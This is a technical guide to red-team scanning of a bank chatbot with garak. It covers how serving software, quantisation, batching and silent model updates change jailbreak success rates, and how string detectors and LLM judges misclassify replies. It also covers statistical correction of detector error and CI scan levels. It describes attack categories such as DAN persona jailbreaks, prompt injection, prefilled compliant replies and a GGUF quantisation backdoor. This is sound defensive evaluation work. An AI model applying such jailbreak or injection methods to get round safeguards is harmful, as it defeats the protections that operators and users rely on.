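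The serving software can affect measured vulnerability even when the chat template is right. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same models on the same hardware with five servers, including vLLM, llama.cpp and Ollama. They set the temperature to zero and applied the chat templates themselves. For one model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, vulnerability to a set of jailbreak prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points between servers. That is about six times the rise from 2% to 3.5% that worried the bank's developers.

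The researchers traced the causes using maths and science questions, where the gap between servers reached 16.6 points. Ollama added a marker at the start of the prompt even when set to use the prompt unchanged. It also applied a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse recent words and can damage long chains of reasoning. Removing the marker raised the DeepSeek model's score on the maths test by 7.35 points, and removing the penalty raised it by 11.67. Smaller differences remained because the servers do arithmetic differently.

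*What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect of switching software depends heavily on the model. With random sampling switched off, moving from plain Hugging Face code to Ollama changed Llama-3.2-1B's benchmark scores by an average of 5.5 points, compared with 1 point for Gemma-3-1B. Adding LangChain, a library for building applications, changed Llama's scores by 4.9 points. The weights and engine stayed the same, so the change came from how LangChain handled the prompt. These tests measured factual knowledge and social bias, so the bank can't use them to estimate how far an ASR would move.

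Limits on reply length can also hide hits. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, cut replies off at 128 tokens. An automated judge found harmful content in 21.1% of the replies from one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, while Kaya labelled 38.3% as harmful. Many replies opened like a refusal and had just begun to comply when the limit cut them off. Reasoning models are more prone to this problem because they write out their working first. Pape and colleagues allowed their reasoning models 32,768 tokens and the others 2,048, whereas the parameter list for garak's REST connector has a default of 150.

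### What quantisation does to refusals

*Quantisation* shrinks a model by storing each weight with less precision. In a 4-bit version, each weight takes one of sixteen values, and the file is about a quarter of its original size. People who run models on their own machines often use such versions. Rounding methods such as AWQ, GPTQ and Q4_K_M (a GGUF format) have very different effects on refusals.

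*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and format, using six models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, the quality of ordinary replies held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points. Seven of the nine were among the 11 combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ. All nine remained after a second judge model relabelled a large sample of the replies, but no human checked the labels.

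Kaya's results are more mixed. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of a set of jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% in its 4-bit version. The 4-bit version also refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, so it was not better at telling the two apart. Qwen2.5-3B complied more often in its 4-bit version in a harsher test, in which Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue.

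| Model and version | Study | Change after quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | Kadadekar | Refused harmful requests 68 points less often |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AWQ | Kadadekar | 62 points less often |
| Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ | Kadadekar | 23 points less often |
| Six models, Q4_K_M | Kadadekar | Refusals changed by less than 3 points, by the judge's count |
| Llama-3.2-3B, default 4-bit | Kaya | Complied with jailbreaks 10 points less often |
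| Qwen2.5-3B, default 4-bit | Kaya | Continued a harmful reply 6 points more often |
| Both of these models, Q4_K_M | Kaya | No significant change |

To find out why, Kaya added other errors to the original weights. Random errors of the same size as the real rounding error moved the models in both directions, and their average effect was near zero. Reversing the sign of the rounding error reversed the effect, and doubling the error roughly doubled it. So the effect depends on how a particular method rounds a particular model, and the number of bits doesn't predict it. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) concludes that compression "systematically degrades guardrails", which is hard to reconcile with these results. Compression can degrade guardrails, but it didn't in most of Kaya's tests.

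A quantised model can also break completely. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), most quantised versions of Gemma-7B gave unsafe replies about as often as the original, at 6% to 7%. The SmoothQuant version gave none, because 99.8% of its replies were invalid. A detector that checks only for harmful content would give it a perfect score. *Mind the Gap* shows how an attacker can also build a model that seems harmless at full precision but misbehaves once converted to GGUF.

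### Whether a local copy can stand in for production

A small or quantised copy of the production model costs little to run, keeps the prompts private and doesn't change unless somebody changes it. But the case for using its attack success rate (ASR) in place of a scan of the production system is weak.

A difference in size alone is enough to make the comparison unreliable. In Kadadekar's results, AWQ lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B by 62 points but that of a larger model in the same family by only 23. The format and the server also add their own errors, which could run in either direction. The copy lacks the chatbot's filters and its connections to the bank's documents unless the developers rebuild them. If the provider doesn't release the production model, any local substitute is a different model.

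Q4_K_M is the best case for a stand-in, since it barely changed how often models refused in either study. But Kadadekar's checks still rejected one of the six Q4_K_M versions, and all the models in both studies were far smaller than those large companies typically rent. Before relying on a copy, the bank would have to run the same prompts against it and the original, then compare the overall rates, because individual verdicts are unstable. In Kaya's tests, even 8-bit versions, which are nearly identical to the originals, changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of the prompts without changing the overall rate significantly.

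A local copy is still useful for finding mistakes in the scan's configuration before paying for 80,000 requests. Developers can also use it to find promising attacks to try on the real chatbot. An attack that fails on the copy may still work in production, so failing there isn't a good enough reason to drop it.

### Why replies vary at temperature zero

Temperature zero removes random sampling, so the same prompt should always get the same reply. It often does on a machine that handles one request at a time. Kaya regenerated 100 replies from each of two models at full precision and got identical text in every case. On a busy server, rounding can make replies differ.

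A computer that keeps only three significant digits can get different results when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4, depending on the order. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real processors keep more digits but have the same problem, and a model's scores come from enormous numbers of additions.

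Servers group requests that arrive together into *batches*, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers during a calculation. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, explain that most serving software gives the same results if it processes the same batch twice, but customers can't control which other requests are in their batch. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny numerical difference can change which one ranks first. Every later token depends on that choice, so a reply that would have started with a refusal can turn into something else.

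Batch conditions seldom change a refusal. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, compared replies from three small models under different batch conditions. Automatic scoring suggested that 0.51% of the verdicts on safety prompts had changed. A manual review of 63 candidates found only 17 real changes in behaviour, which lowered the rate to about 0.16%, or one or two replies in a scan of 1,000. Across 15 models, the automatically scored rate ranged from zero to 2.39%, and changes towards refusal outnumbered changes towards compliance by 159 to 81.

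vLLM has an optional mode that keeps the arithmetic the same whatever the batch size. Kadadekar tried it on 55 prompts whose verdicts had changed before. Under the standard mode, 22 of them changed again, and under the batch-invariant mode none did.

Deterministic serving is slower. Pape and colleagues recommend that developers of serving software offer it as a mode for debugging and validation, but consider it impractical to remove all this variation from servers that handle heavy traffic. If the bank's live server runs in the fast mode, a deterministic scan also tests a slightly different system from the one customers use. For most scans, repeated sampling at the live settings is a better use of the money. The deterministic mode is more useful for investigating a single hit that appears in some runs but not others.

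### Model versions and silent changes

Providers often sell the same model under a dated name, such as `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, which should always refer to the same version, and an alias, such as `gpt-4o`, which the provider can move to a newer version at any time. A baseline needs the dated name, because with an alias, the baseline and a later scan may test different models without anyone noticing. A router, which passes requests on to several providers, adds another uncertainty, since two requests for the same model can end up on different companies' servers.

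Even when a model has a dated name, the system around it can change. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, cite Anthropic's report on three bugs in August 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 while the API stayed the same. In their own small trial, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspected a silent change, but with three to five runs per prompt, chance could also explain the difference. System prompts can also change without notice. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which Grok used a modified system prompt on the social network X.

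Repeating a full scan every hour to catch such changes would cost too much. Chauvin and colleagues propose a much smaller test, which uses the *log probabilities* of tokens, the logarithms of the probabilities from which the backend draws. It works as follows:

1. Send the single letter "x" several times, ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.
2. Do the same later.
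3. For each token *i*, average its log probability in each period, giving $\bar{a}_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar{a}_i^{(2)}$.
4. Calculate the average distance between the two periods over all *n* tokens:

$$S = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| \bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)} \right|$$

5. Mix the records from both periods, split them at random into two groups, and calculate *S* again. Repeat this many times.

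If the averages for two tokens move from −0.5 to −0.8 and from −1.6 to −1.2, *S* is (0.3 + 0.4) / 2 = 0.35. Whether this is large depends on how much the endpoint normally fluctuates, which the random splits measure. If only 1% of the random splits give an *S* as large as the real one, ordinary fluctuation is an unlikely explanation.

In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of additional training. Chauvin and colleagues put its cost at 14 cents per endpoint for a year of hourly checks, compared with 146 dollars and 332 dollars for two alternatives. They then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. All but three affected models with openly available weights, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The count is uncertain because no provider confirmed a specific change,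 though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The researchers also set a high threshold, so they may have missed smaller changes.

The main limitation is that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a large router, return log probabilities. Other tests need only the text of the replies:

- *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses prompts for which several next tokens are nearly tied, since a slight change to the model alters the balance between them. It matches the accuracy of methods that use log probabilities, at about a thirtieth of the cost of earlier text-only tests.
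- *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) sends every endpoint the same fixed set of prompts and accumulates evidence over time, so the tester can stop as soon as it is strong enough.
- *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares an API with a trusted copy of the model. It allows for a provider that substitutes another model for only some requests, and it uses prompts that resemble ordinary traffic so that the provider can't single them out.

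None of these tests measures security. New hardware might set off an alarm without changing the model's refusals, and the tests might miss a new filter on users' prompts because it doesn't react to the letter "x". The bank has good reason to repeat the baseline scan after an alarm, but the lack of an alarm doesn't justify skipping the next scan.

### Providers' rules on attack prompts

The bank rents the model behind its chatbot, so whether it may scan also depends on the provider's terms. To the provider's monitoring system, a scan can look like a customer trying hundreds of times to misuse the model. Terms differ between providers and change over time, so the developers should read the current ones before the first scan and get written permission if the terms are unclear. They should also use a separate account for testing, so that a suspension during the scan doesn't take the live chatbot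 offline.

A high volume of requests can cause trouble even when their content is allowed. garak's maintainers advise contacting an endpoint's operators before greatly increasing the number of parallel requests, since dropped requests show up on the operators' dashboards and may lead them to investigate. By default, garak identifies itself as a vulnerability scanner in the header of its web requests. This is courteous, but it also lets a filter treat the scan differently from a customer's messages. If the bank's firewall blocks requests identified as coming from a scanner, for instance, the scan will pass without testing the chatbot.

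### Security flaws in local serving software

Running the model in-house avoids the provider's rules, but the bank then has to secure the serving software itself. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 7 August 2026) describes ten vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, the engine inside Ollama, LM Studio and hundreds of smaller projects. When the researchers checked on 1 June, five still had no fix, including the two most serious, which score 9.2 out of 10 for severity. The researchers could not complete the disclosure process with the maintainers, so they published their own patches for those five.

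The two most serious flaws affect llama.cpp's web server when its operator has set it to unload an idle model. The server can free the model's memory while a request is still using it, an error that attackers can sometimes exploit. Other flaws arise because the software doesn't check the sizes stated in a model file against the file's contents, so a malicious GGUF file is dangerous in itself. Some of the ten flaws are harder to exploit. OSV's *CVE-2026-43630* gives a score of 6.3 to one that leaks memory contents into the server's logs, and notes that the attacker must already be able to write to a particular directory. Build b8487 fixed that flaw.

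The server's default settings add to the risk because they require no login and typically allow connections from any machine that can reach it. A server set up for a single scan might therefore be open to the whole office network. Developers should allow connections only from the machine that runs garak, turn off idle unloading, take model files only from sources they trust, and install fixes promptly. Updates also change the backend, so developers need to repeat the baseline scan after each one.

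## How replies are judged and how often the judgement is wrong

The bank's developers count the replies that a detector marks as hits, but the bank wants to know how often the chatbot breaks its rules. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats the attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of how often the rules are broken. It defines success by an ideal test, such as an expert's ruling on whether a reply violates company policy, and the detector is often a poor substitute for that test.

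A detector can also accurately apply a bad definition of unsafe behaviour. Chouldechova and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a definition that counts any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe. A text search would apply this definition without error, but the resulting ASR would be worthless.

A *breach* is a reply that breaks the rules, whether or not a detector marks it as a hit. Detectors can miss breaches and mark acceptable replies as hits. The rates of both errors depend a good deal on how the detector works.

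### String and pattern matching

The simplest detectors search the reply for fixed text. DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", is a family of jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to play a character with no rules. garak's detector for it looks for "[DAN]", "DAN:" and "DAN Mode enabled". The search takes almost no computation and always gives the same result for the same reply.

If the bank's chatbot answers a DAN prompt by saying it will remain the bank's assistant, the detector finds no marker and correctly records a pass. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which the detector was wrong. A model took on a related persona and opened its reply with "ANTI-DAN here!", followed by a harmless promise to be careful. The detector was searching for "ANTI-DAN:" with a colon, so it recorded a pass even though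 the attack had changed the model's persona. garak's reference page still lists that marker with the colon.

Pattern matching looks for text in a certain format rather than exact words. To catch leaked card numbers, the bank could search for any run of 16 digits, but this would also wrongly flag "Please quote case number 4000 1234 5678 9010 when you call."

Other string detectors look for signs that an attack failed. garak's `MitigationBypass` searches for phrases typical of refusals and records a hit if it finds none. According to garak's reference page, the phrases come from ChatGPT's refusals in a public collection of conversations. A model that refuses in other words can easily fail this test. If the bank's new chatbot answers a request for investment advice with "Our branch staff would be glad to talk about savings with you", the detector may find none of its phrases and count the polite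 deflection as a successful attack.

The choice between the two approaches can decide the result. AVID (2026), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists a garak scan of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, with one DAN probe. The marker search passed all 127 replies and the refusal search passed 67, so the ASR was 0% or 47%, depending on the search. In the 60 disputed replies, the model may have ignored the persona and answered innocuously, or it may have complied without using the marker. Somebody would have to read them to find out.

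### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort texts into categories, and it is usually much smaller than a chat model. garak can load classifiers from Hugging Face as detectors. Its own refusal classifier is a version of the language model ModernBERT trained on about 19,900 synthetic samples. garak records a hit if this classifier doesn't label the reply as a refusal.

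A classifier can detect a refusal without matching an exact phrase. For example, it has a good chance of recognising "Savings accounts I can do, but choosing funds is a job for an adviser", which contains neither an apology nor "I can't".

This classifier can misjudge long replies because it reads at most 8,192 tokens and garak's default settings cut off the rest. If a reasoning model writes 9,000 tokens of working before declining, and the backend returns the working as part of the reply, the refusal is cut off and the reply will probably count as a hit.

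Even an accurate refusal classifier detects only whether the model refused, so it doesn't distinguish a breach from a harmless answer such as "The branch opens at nine."

### Language-model judges

A scanner that uses a judge puts the reply into a prompt, usually with the goal of the attack, and sends it to a language model for a verdict. The verdict depends as much on the judge's instructions as on the model used as the judge. garak has one judge that checks whether the tested model refused and another that checks whether the reply contains harmful content that achieves the attacker's goal. The second follows the instructions of JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, which classify a reply as safe if it opens agreeably but contains no harmful content.

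If a model replies only "Sure, I'd be happy to help with that!" and each judge follows its own instructions, the harmful-content judge should record a pass and the refusal judge should record a hit.

Judges can also be wrong about replies that most people would find easy to assess. In one of Brokman and colleagues' examples, a chatbot refused to explain how to hack a school's computers. Giskard had used a language model to write the requirements for a good answer, and one requirement was a reporting mechanism for users. The refusal didn't mention one, so the judge failed it.

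Judges can also make mistakes because they lack information. Trend Micro's *LLM as a Judge* finds that judges classify well when they have all the information they need, as when they decide whether a piece of code is malicious, but do worse when the answer depends on outside facts. If a chatbot recommends a software package, the judge can't tell from the reply whether the package exists, and may decide that a real but obscure one is made up. A lookup in the package registry would show whether it exists.

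### Four scanners in 2024

Brokman and colleagues at Fujitsu Research made an early attempt to measure how often scanners misjudge replies. In the second half of 2024 they ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval against four models: Command R, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and GPT-4o. The scanners sent about 5,000 attack prompts in total. The researchers then labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand and compared their labels with the scanners' verdicts.

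Every scanner made substantial errors. Garak was the worst, misclassifying up to 37% of attacks. The tools that relied on judges, PyRIT and Giskard, were the most reliable overall, but a judge's error could vary greatly between targets. For PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, the reported margin of error was 0.1% on Command R and 22.7% on Llama 3.

Some of the rules were crude. One of Giskard's string detectors treated any reply containing the word "unethical" as a refusal, so it passed a reply stating that the model was willing to produce unethical content. In another case, a model gave two answers to the same question, one that refused and one that complied. The judge identified the harmful answer but marked the attack as failed because it treated any refusal as a failure of the attack.

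These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the study tested garak 0.9, and the current release is 0.18.0. The 37% also comes from only 90 garak prompts, which the researchers labelled from two probe modules to represent a group of 2,852. They left out ambiguous replies, which a detector in everyday use can't do, so its error rate on all replies could well be higher.

### Replacing garak's default detectors

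A newer Fujitsu study, *When Scanners Lie*, by Erez, Hofman, Nizri and Vainshtein, focuses on garak. In March 2026 the researchers reported scans of Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini with garak 0.13.2. They scanned each model three times at temperature zero, using 25 categories of attack with up to 100 prompts in each, and collected about 23,000 replies.

In the first comparison, two detectors scored the same replies. One was garak's default for the category, usually a rule such as a string search. The other was Grok-4.1, acting as a judge with general instructions for recognising a successful attack. Because the replies were the same, any difference in the attack success rate (ASR) had to come from the detectors.

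The two detectors disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. The lowest disagreement was 1.3% and the highest was 97%, in a category that tests whether the model can be made to support false claims. Two detectors deciding by coin flip would disagree about half the time, so 97% suggests that these two were applying nearly opposite criteria.

To find out which was right, the researchers had a third model, GPT-5.2, label the replies in the 22 unstable categories. Measured against those labels, garak's defaults were 72% accurate and Grok-4.1 was 89% accurate. The researchers also tried two other judges, GPT-4o and Microsoft's Phi-4. These are the results for five of the categories:

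| Attack | garak's default | Grok-4.1 | GPT-4o | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Get the model to support false claims | 2.0% | 93.7% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| Get the model to write malware | 20.7% | 95.3% | 96.0% | 86.3% |
| Direct prompt injection (`promptinject`) | 79.7% | 91.0% | 95.0% | 92.0% |
| Get the model to recite its training text | 88.0% | 79.0% | 60.7% | 57.0% |
| Jailbreak refined by an attacker model | 82.1% | 74.6% | 85.1% | 94.0% |
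| All 22 categories | 72.4% | 89.3% | 85.3% | 82.0% |

All three judges were more accurate overall than garak's defaults, but none was the most accurate in every category. A majority vote of the three was 88.1% accurate, slightly less than Grok-4.1 alone. The defaults were more accurate than Grok-4.1 in four categories. In one of them, the attack asks the model to reproduce a standard test string used by antivirus and spam filters. A text search can recognise such a string exactly, and the default was right every time.

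The bank's developers ran their first scan with `promptinject` and got 12 hits in 200 replies. If the default detector were 79.7% accurate on the bank's chatbot too, about 40 of its 200 verdicts would be wrong. At most 12 of those could be false hits, so at least 28 would be missed breaches, and the true ASR would be at least 14% rather than the measured 6%. The detector's accuracy may differ on this chatbot, but the calculation shows why low scores need checking as much as high ones.

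Replacing every detector with a judge added $5.25 to a scan that cost about $15. Replacing only the few detectors with the most to gain raised accuracy from 72% to 81.9% for 15 cents, and replacing a further group raised it to 88.6% for $1.66. Accuracy peaked at 89.9% with 17 replacements and then fell slightly, because the last few default detectors were more accurate than the judge. Almost half of the judge's input tokens came from one category, in which attacks are hidden inside long documents.

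The researchers also give each attack success rate (ASR) an uncertainty range of up to 33 percentage points on either side. The range on each side equals the judge's error rate. This is a worst case, because the ASR would be off by that much only if all the errors ran in the same direction. In practice, false hits and missed breaches partly cancel out.

### How far to trust the 72% and 89%

The study's main weakness is that its reference labels came from another model, GPT-5.2. If Grok-4.1 and GPT-5.2 make the same mistake, the study counts Grok-4.1's judgement as correct. This is a particular concern for invented software packages, where Grok-4.1 scored 96.3%, because GPT-5.2 received the goal, the prompt and the reply but no package registry. Agreement between the two models in that category therefore doesn't show that either was right.

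The study's first author checked 200 of GPT-5.2's labels by hand and agreed with 93% of them. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 counted the reply as a successful attack and he did not. The other four were the reverse. GPT-5.2 therefore counted six more successes than he did, a difference of 3 percentage points. That is twice the 1.5-point rise, from 2% to 3.5%, that worried the bank. A second person labelling the same replies would have shown how much of the disagreement came from unclear criteria.

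Hofman and Vainshtein worked on both Fujitsu studies, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Kaya's tests of quantised models provide some outside support. The automated judge in those tests also missed many harmful replies, though this may be because the replies were cut short.

In many categories, changing only the detector moves the score by far more than 1.5 points. That broad finding is more useful to the bank than the exact percentages. The 72% may be out of date, because garak has released several versions since 0.13.2 and any of them could have changed the defaults.

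### garak's own measurements

garak's maintainers test detectors too. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how they run detectors on labelled replies and calculate three figures. *Precision* is the share of hits that are real breaches. *Recall* is the share of real breaches that the detector marks as hits. The *F1 score* combines the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

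The maintainers rank detectors by F1. They call a score above 0.8 excellent, 0.6 to 0.8 good, 0.4 to 0.6 moderate, 0.2 to 0.4 poor, and anything lower critical. If they have at least 50 labelled replies, they also give a 95% confidence interval for F1, which they calculate by *bootstrapping*. They draw 10,000 samples from the labelled replies, with repeats allowed, and calculate F1 for each sample. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of these scores.

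The scores are in `detector_metrics_summary.json`, which the maintainers update when they run new evaluations. Developers should look up the detectors they use in the copy that comes with their version of garak, because the numbers in the documentation only illustrate the file's format. Some detectors have no score yet. The labels come partly from people and partly from a group of language models, so the reservation about model-made labels applies here too.

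F1 is a reasonable way to rank detectors, but it depends on how common breaches are in the labelled set. Suppose a detector catches 80% of breaches and wrongly marks 10% of acceptable replies. If half of the labelled replies are breaches, its precision is 89% and its F1 is 0.84, which is excellent. If only 5% are breaches, false hits outnumber real ones, so precision falls to 30% and F1 to 0.43, which is moderate. The second case is much closer to what the bank would find in a scan of a reasonably safe chatbot.

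The maintainers add that F1 may mean little for string detectors such as the one for DAN, because a missed breach shows that the list of markers has a gap, not that the search has malfunctioned. That is fair to the detector's author, but a missed breach makes the attack success rate (ASR) wrong whatever the cause.

Two figures in the file don't depend on how common breaches are. One is recall for hits, also called the *true positive rate* (TPR). The other is recall for passes, which equals one minus the *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of acceptable replies that the detector wrongly marks as hits. If these figures are available for a detector, garak uses them to calculate the confidence intervals in its scan reports. Otherwise, according to garak's page on reporting, garak calculates them as if the detector were perfect.

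### How detector errors change the ASR

The ASR that a scan reports is a mixture of breaches that the detector caught and acceptable replies that it got wrong:

$$\text{observed ASR} = \text{TPR} \times \text{true ASR} + \text{FPR} \times (1 - \text{true ASR})$$

Take the detector with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, and suppose the true ASR doubles from 5% to 10% between two scans of 1,000 replies:

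| | First scan | Second scan |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 50 | 100 |
| Breaches marked as hits | 40 | 80 |
| Acceptable replies marked as hits | 95 | 90 |
| Total hits | 135 | 170 |
| Observed ASR | 13.5% | 17% |
| True ASR | 5% | 10% |

Both scores are too high, and they understate the change: the true rate doubles, but the measured rate rises by only about a quarter. The detector multiplies any change in the true rate by TPR minus FPR, which is 0.7 here, so a rise of 5 percentage points is measured as 3.5.

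When breaches are rare, false hits outnumber missed breaches, so the observed ASR is too high. The opposite happens when breaches are common. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) work out the true ASR at which the two errors cancel out, which is one third for this detector. A chatbot with no breaches would still have an observed ASR of 10%, so it could never meet the bank's limit of 3%.

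If the developers know both error rates, they can rearrange the formula to recover the true ASR:

$$\text{true ASR} = \frac{\text{observed ASR} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

For the first scan this gives (0.135 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 5%, and for the second (0.17 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 10%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

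The formula can also reveal bad assumptions. The bank's original baseline had an ASR of 2%. With an FPR of 0.1, the corrected figure would be −11%, which is impossible. The detector's false positive rate in that scan must have been much lower, because even if all 20 of its hits were false, it would have wrongly marked only about 2% of the acceptable replies.

### Estimating the error rates by hand

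To use the correction, somebody has to label a sample of the target's replies and compare the labels with the detector's verdicts. A quick look at the replies is a sensible start, and garak's *analyze* lists a script for this, `qual_review`, which collects ten positive and ten negative examples from failing probes. These are enough to spot a very inaccurate detector but far too few to estimate an error rate. The script may also miss a detector that passes everything, because it concentrates on probes with many failures.

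The developers need to read a random sample of the passes as well as the hits, even when there are as few hits as the 35 in the bank's second scan. Reading only the hits would remove the false ones but leave every missed breach counted as a pass, so the corrected ASR could only go down.

The sample has to be fairly large. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the standard error of the corrected ASR, which measures how far it is likely to be from the truth:

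$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}} \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}}$$

Here *p* is the observed ASR, *n* is the number of replies in the scan, and *θ* is the corrected ASR. The developers have labelled $m_0$ acceptable replies and $m_1$ breaches. The first term under the root comes from chance variation in the scan, and the other two come from uncertainty about the detector.

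Suppose they label 100 replies of each kind for the scan that scored 13.5%. The three terms are 0.000117, 0.000812 and 0.000004, and the standard error is 4.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about 8.6 points either side of 5%, so the true ASR could be anywhere from zero to nearly 14%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about false positives, which is the middle term.

When breaches are rare, labelling mostly acceptable replies gives a narrower interval. Splitting the same 200 labels into 180 acceptable replies and 20 breaches narrows it to 6.8 points either side. Lee and colleagues propose labelling about ten replies of each kind first, then using rough estimates of the error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labels. Their recommended interval also includes small adjustments that make it more reliable for small samples.

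A poor detector makes the correction nearly useless. If the true positive rate is 0.6 and the false positive rate is 0.4, the correction divides by their difference, 0.2, which multiplies every uncertainty by five. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable in these conditions.

The same paper considers a method called PPI++, which starts from the breach rate in the hand-labelled replies and uses the judge only to adjust it. For example, the developers label 200 of the 1,000 replies and find that 6% are breaches. The judge marked 14% of those 200 as hits, but only 13.5% of all 1,000. The sample therefore seems to have a slightly higher breach rate than the whole scan, so the simplest form of the method lowers the estimate by half a percentage point, to 5.5%. The full method scales this adjustment to minimise the estimate's uncertainty.

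With PPI++, the developers need new hand labels for each chatbot. Rogan and Gladen's correction lets them reuse one set of error rates, but only if the judge makes the same errors on both chatbots, which is doubtful if the two write in different styles. If it does, comparing two scans is easier than measuring either one, because the false positives cancel out. The true change is the observed change divided by TPR minus FPR, which here is (17 − 13.5) / 0.7 = 5 points. Any detector whose TPR is higher than its FPR will then get the direction of the change right on average.

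### When the judge model changes

A judge is a language model accessed through a connector, so it can change without warning in all the ways the target can. A change in the judge can alter the score in a way that looks just like a regression in the target.

Suppose the bank's old chatbot produced 13 breaches in 1,000 replies. The judge correctly flagged ten of them and wrongly flagged ten acceptable replies, giving 20 hits and an ASR of 2%. The provider then updates the judge model. The new version is slightly stricter and flags the same ten breaches, but it also wrongly flags 25 acceptable replies. The total rises to 35 hits, or 3.5%, the same rate the bank found after changing its own model, even though the chatbot has not changed this time.

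A more accurate judge can cause just as much confusion. Suppose an update to the judge raises its TPR from 0.8 to 0.95 and lowers its FPR from 0.1 to 0.02, while the chatbot's true ASR rises from 5% to 10%. The observed ASR falls from 13.5% to 11.3%, so the developers would see an improvement even though attacks succeeded twice as often.

*When Scanners Lie* reports that changing the judge from GPT-4o to Grok-4.1 raised overall accuracy by only 4 points, but this figure hides larger changes for particular attacks. Accuracy rose by 18 points for attacks that try to make the model recite its training text, and fell by more than 10 for jailbreaks refined by an attacker model.

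Judgements can change when the scanner's defaults change. By default, garak's general judges use Llama 3 70B, while its *agent breaker* detector, for attacks on an AI agent's tools, uses gpt-oss-120b. One scan can therefore depend on two judge models, and a new garak release can replace either. Developers should name the judge in their own configuration, use a dated version if a provider hosts it, and save the judge's instructions with the baseline. An open model on the bank's own server is safer still, because its weights stay the same until somebody replaces them.

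Developers can regularly check the judge against a small set of hand-labelled replies, but this will reveal only large changes in its error rates. If the false positive rate rose from 1% to 2.5%, the judge would wrongly flag about five of 200 acceptable replies instead of two, and the developers could easily attribute the difference to chance.

For a stronger test, the developers can run the new judge over the old chatbot's 1,000 replies in the baseline's report file and compare its verdicts with the old judge's one by one. The replies are identical, so any difference in the verdicts comes from the judge, including its random variation. They can then use the new verdicts as the baseline and compare both chatbots under one judge. They should keep a copy of the old version of garak for this, because garak's analysis scripts are designed for report files from the same release and may not read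 older ones correctly.

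## Running scans in a continuous integration pipeline

The bank's developers change the chatbot several times a day, which is too often to start each scan by hand. Most changes begin as a *pull request*, a proposed edit to the shared code that colleagues review before merging it. A CI service such as GitHub Actions or GitLab CI can start a scan whenever someone opens a pull request, or at a set time each night.

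### Three levels of scan

A default garak run needs 80,000 requests or more, which would cost $192 at the token prices assumed earlier. A team that opened 30 pull requests a day and ran the full scan on each would pay $5,760 a day, and every developer would wait more than an hour for a result. It makes more sense to run a small scan often and a large one rarely:

| Level | When it runs | What it sends | Replies | Cost |
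|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | On every relevant pull request | 40 fixed prompts, five replies each | 200 | $0.48 |
| Nightly | Once a night | Most probes, with fewer prompts and two replies each | About 8,000 | About $19 |
| Full | Before a release or a change of model | All chosen probes at full size, plus adaptive dialogues | 80,000 or more | $192 or more |

The quick scan catches obvious damage while the developer still remembers the change. For example, a developer shortening the system prompt might delete the sentence that bans investment advice, and 40 prompts are enough to detect this. The prompts stay the same in every run so that harder attacks can't cause a new failure.

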